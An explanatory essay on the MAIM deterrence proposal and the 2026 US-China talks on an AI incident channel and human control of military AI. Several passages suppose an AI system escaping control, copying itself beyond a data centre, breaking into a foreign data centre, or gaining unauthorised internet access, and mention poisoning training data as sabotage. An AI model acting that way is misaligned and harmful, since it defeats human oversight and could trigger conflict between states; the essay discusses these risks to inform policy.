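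Resilience is the safer choice for a government that is unsure how fast AI will improve, because most resilience measures would be useful whatever the pace. Backup power and better cybersecurity also don't require anyone to judge correctly that a rival is about to succeed. Their main weakness is that they do nothing to stop a reckless project in another country.

### What sabotage can do about AI systems themselves

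MAIM could reduce the risk of loss of control by delaying such projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think an all-out recursion would probably lead to loss of control. They also worry that governments afraid of falling behind would accept a risk of more than 10 percent. By comparison, the American physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

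A delay helps only if developers use the time to make their systems safer. The threat of sabotage could instead push them into secret projects that outside experts can't examine. Hendrycks and colleagues list corrupting training data as a possible method of sabotage, but this might make a model dangerous instead of useless, causing the problem that sabotage is supposed to prevent.

MAIM is of little use once an AI system has escaped, because its threats are aimed at governments, which can decide to stop a project. Destroying the developer's data centre might have little effect on a system with copies elsewhere. If the system was confined to a known data centre, some of the same tools, such as a cyberattack or a joint off-switch, could still work as denial.

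Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that if a single powerful system escaped human control, people might never regain it. Wang returned to this danger on 22 November 2026, writing that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

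Under MAIM, a rogue AI could also lead one state to retaliate against another by mistake. If an escaped American system broke into a Chinese data centre, China might see the intrusion as American sabotage and respond. The two governments would need a way to tell each other what had happened, and some reason to believe what they heard.

### What the US-China talks have produced

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, and that chip export controls were kept out of the discussion. Within a week the American and Chinese governments had both announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except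 that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

Neither announcement defined an incident. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 reported that negotiators had run short of time and planned to discuss specifics in November. It listed questions they could discuss, such as what counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly each side must report one, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to report.

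Experts disagreed about how serious an AI incident should be before the United States and China notify each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that the governments might do so when an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's lower threshold would give earlier warning but many more alerts. He added that both countries would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents.

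These details were still missing in mid-November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted investor Stephen Wu, who asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements also didn't cover what would happen after an alert.

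Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency gave a broader account, saying Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

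Even with a working channel, a government that had ordered an attack could call and falsely blame a rogue AI, so any such claim would need evidence, such as records of what the system had done. Those records might reveal the company's secrets or weaknesses in its defences, which is another reason to agree in advance on what each side must share.

The channel also concerns incidents that have already begun. MAIM requires earlier limits, on the research that might produce a dominant or uncontrollable system, and neither government has announced any. The closest item on the American agenda was an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, which Bessent expected from the November talks. The two governments planned the next round for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Agreeing on a definition of a serious loss of control would be a modest result, but would give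 them a first shared threshold.
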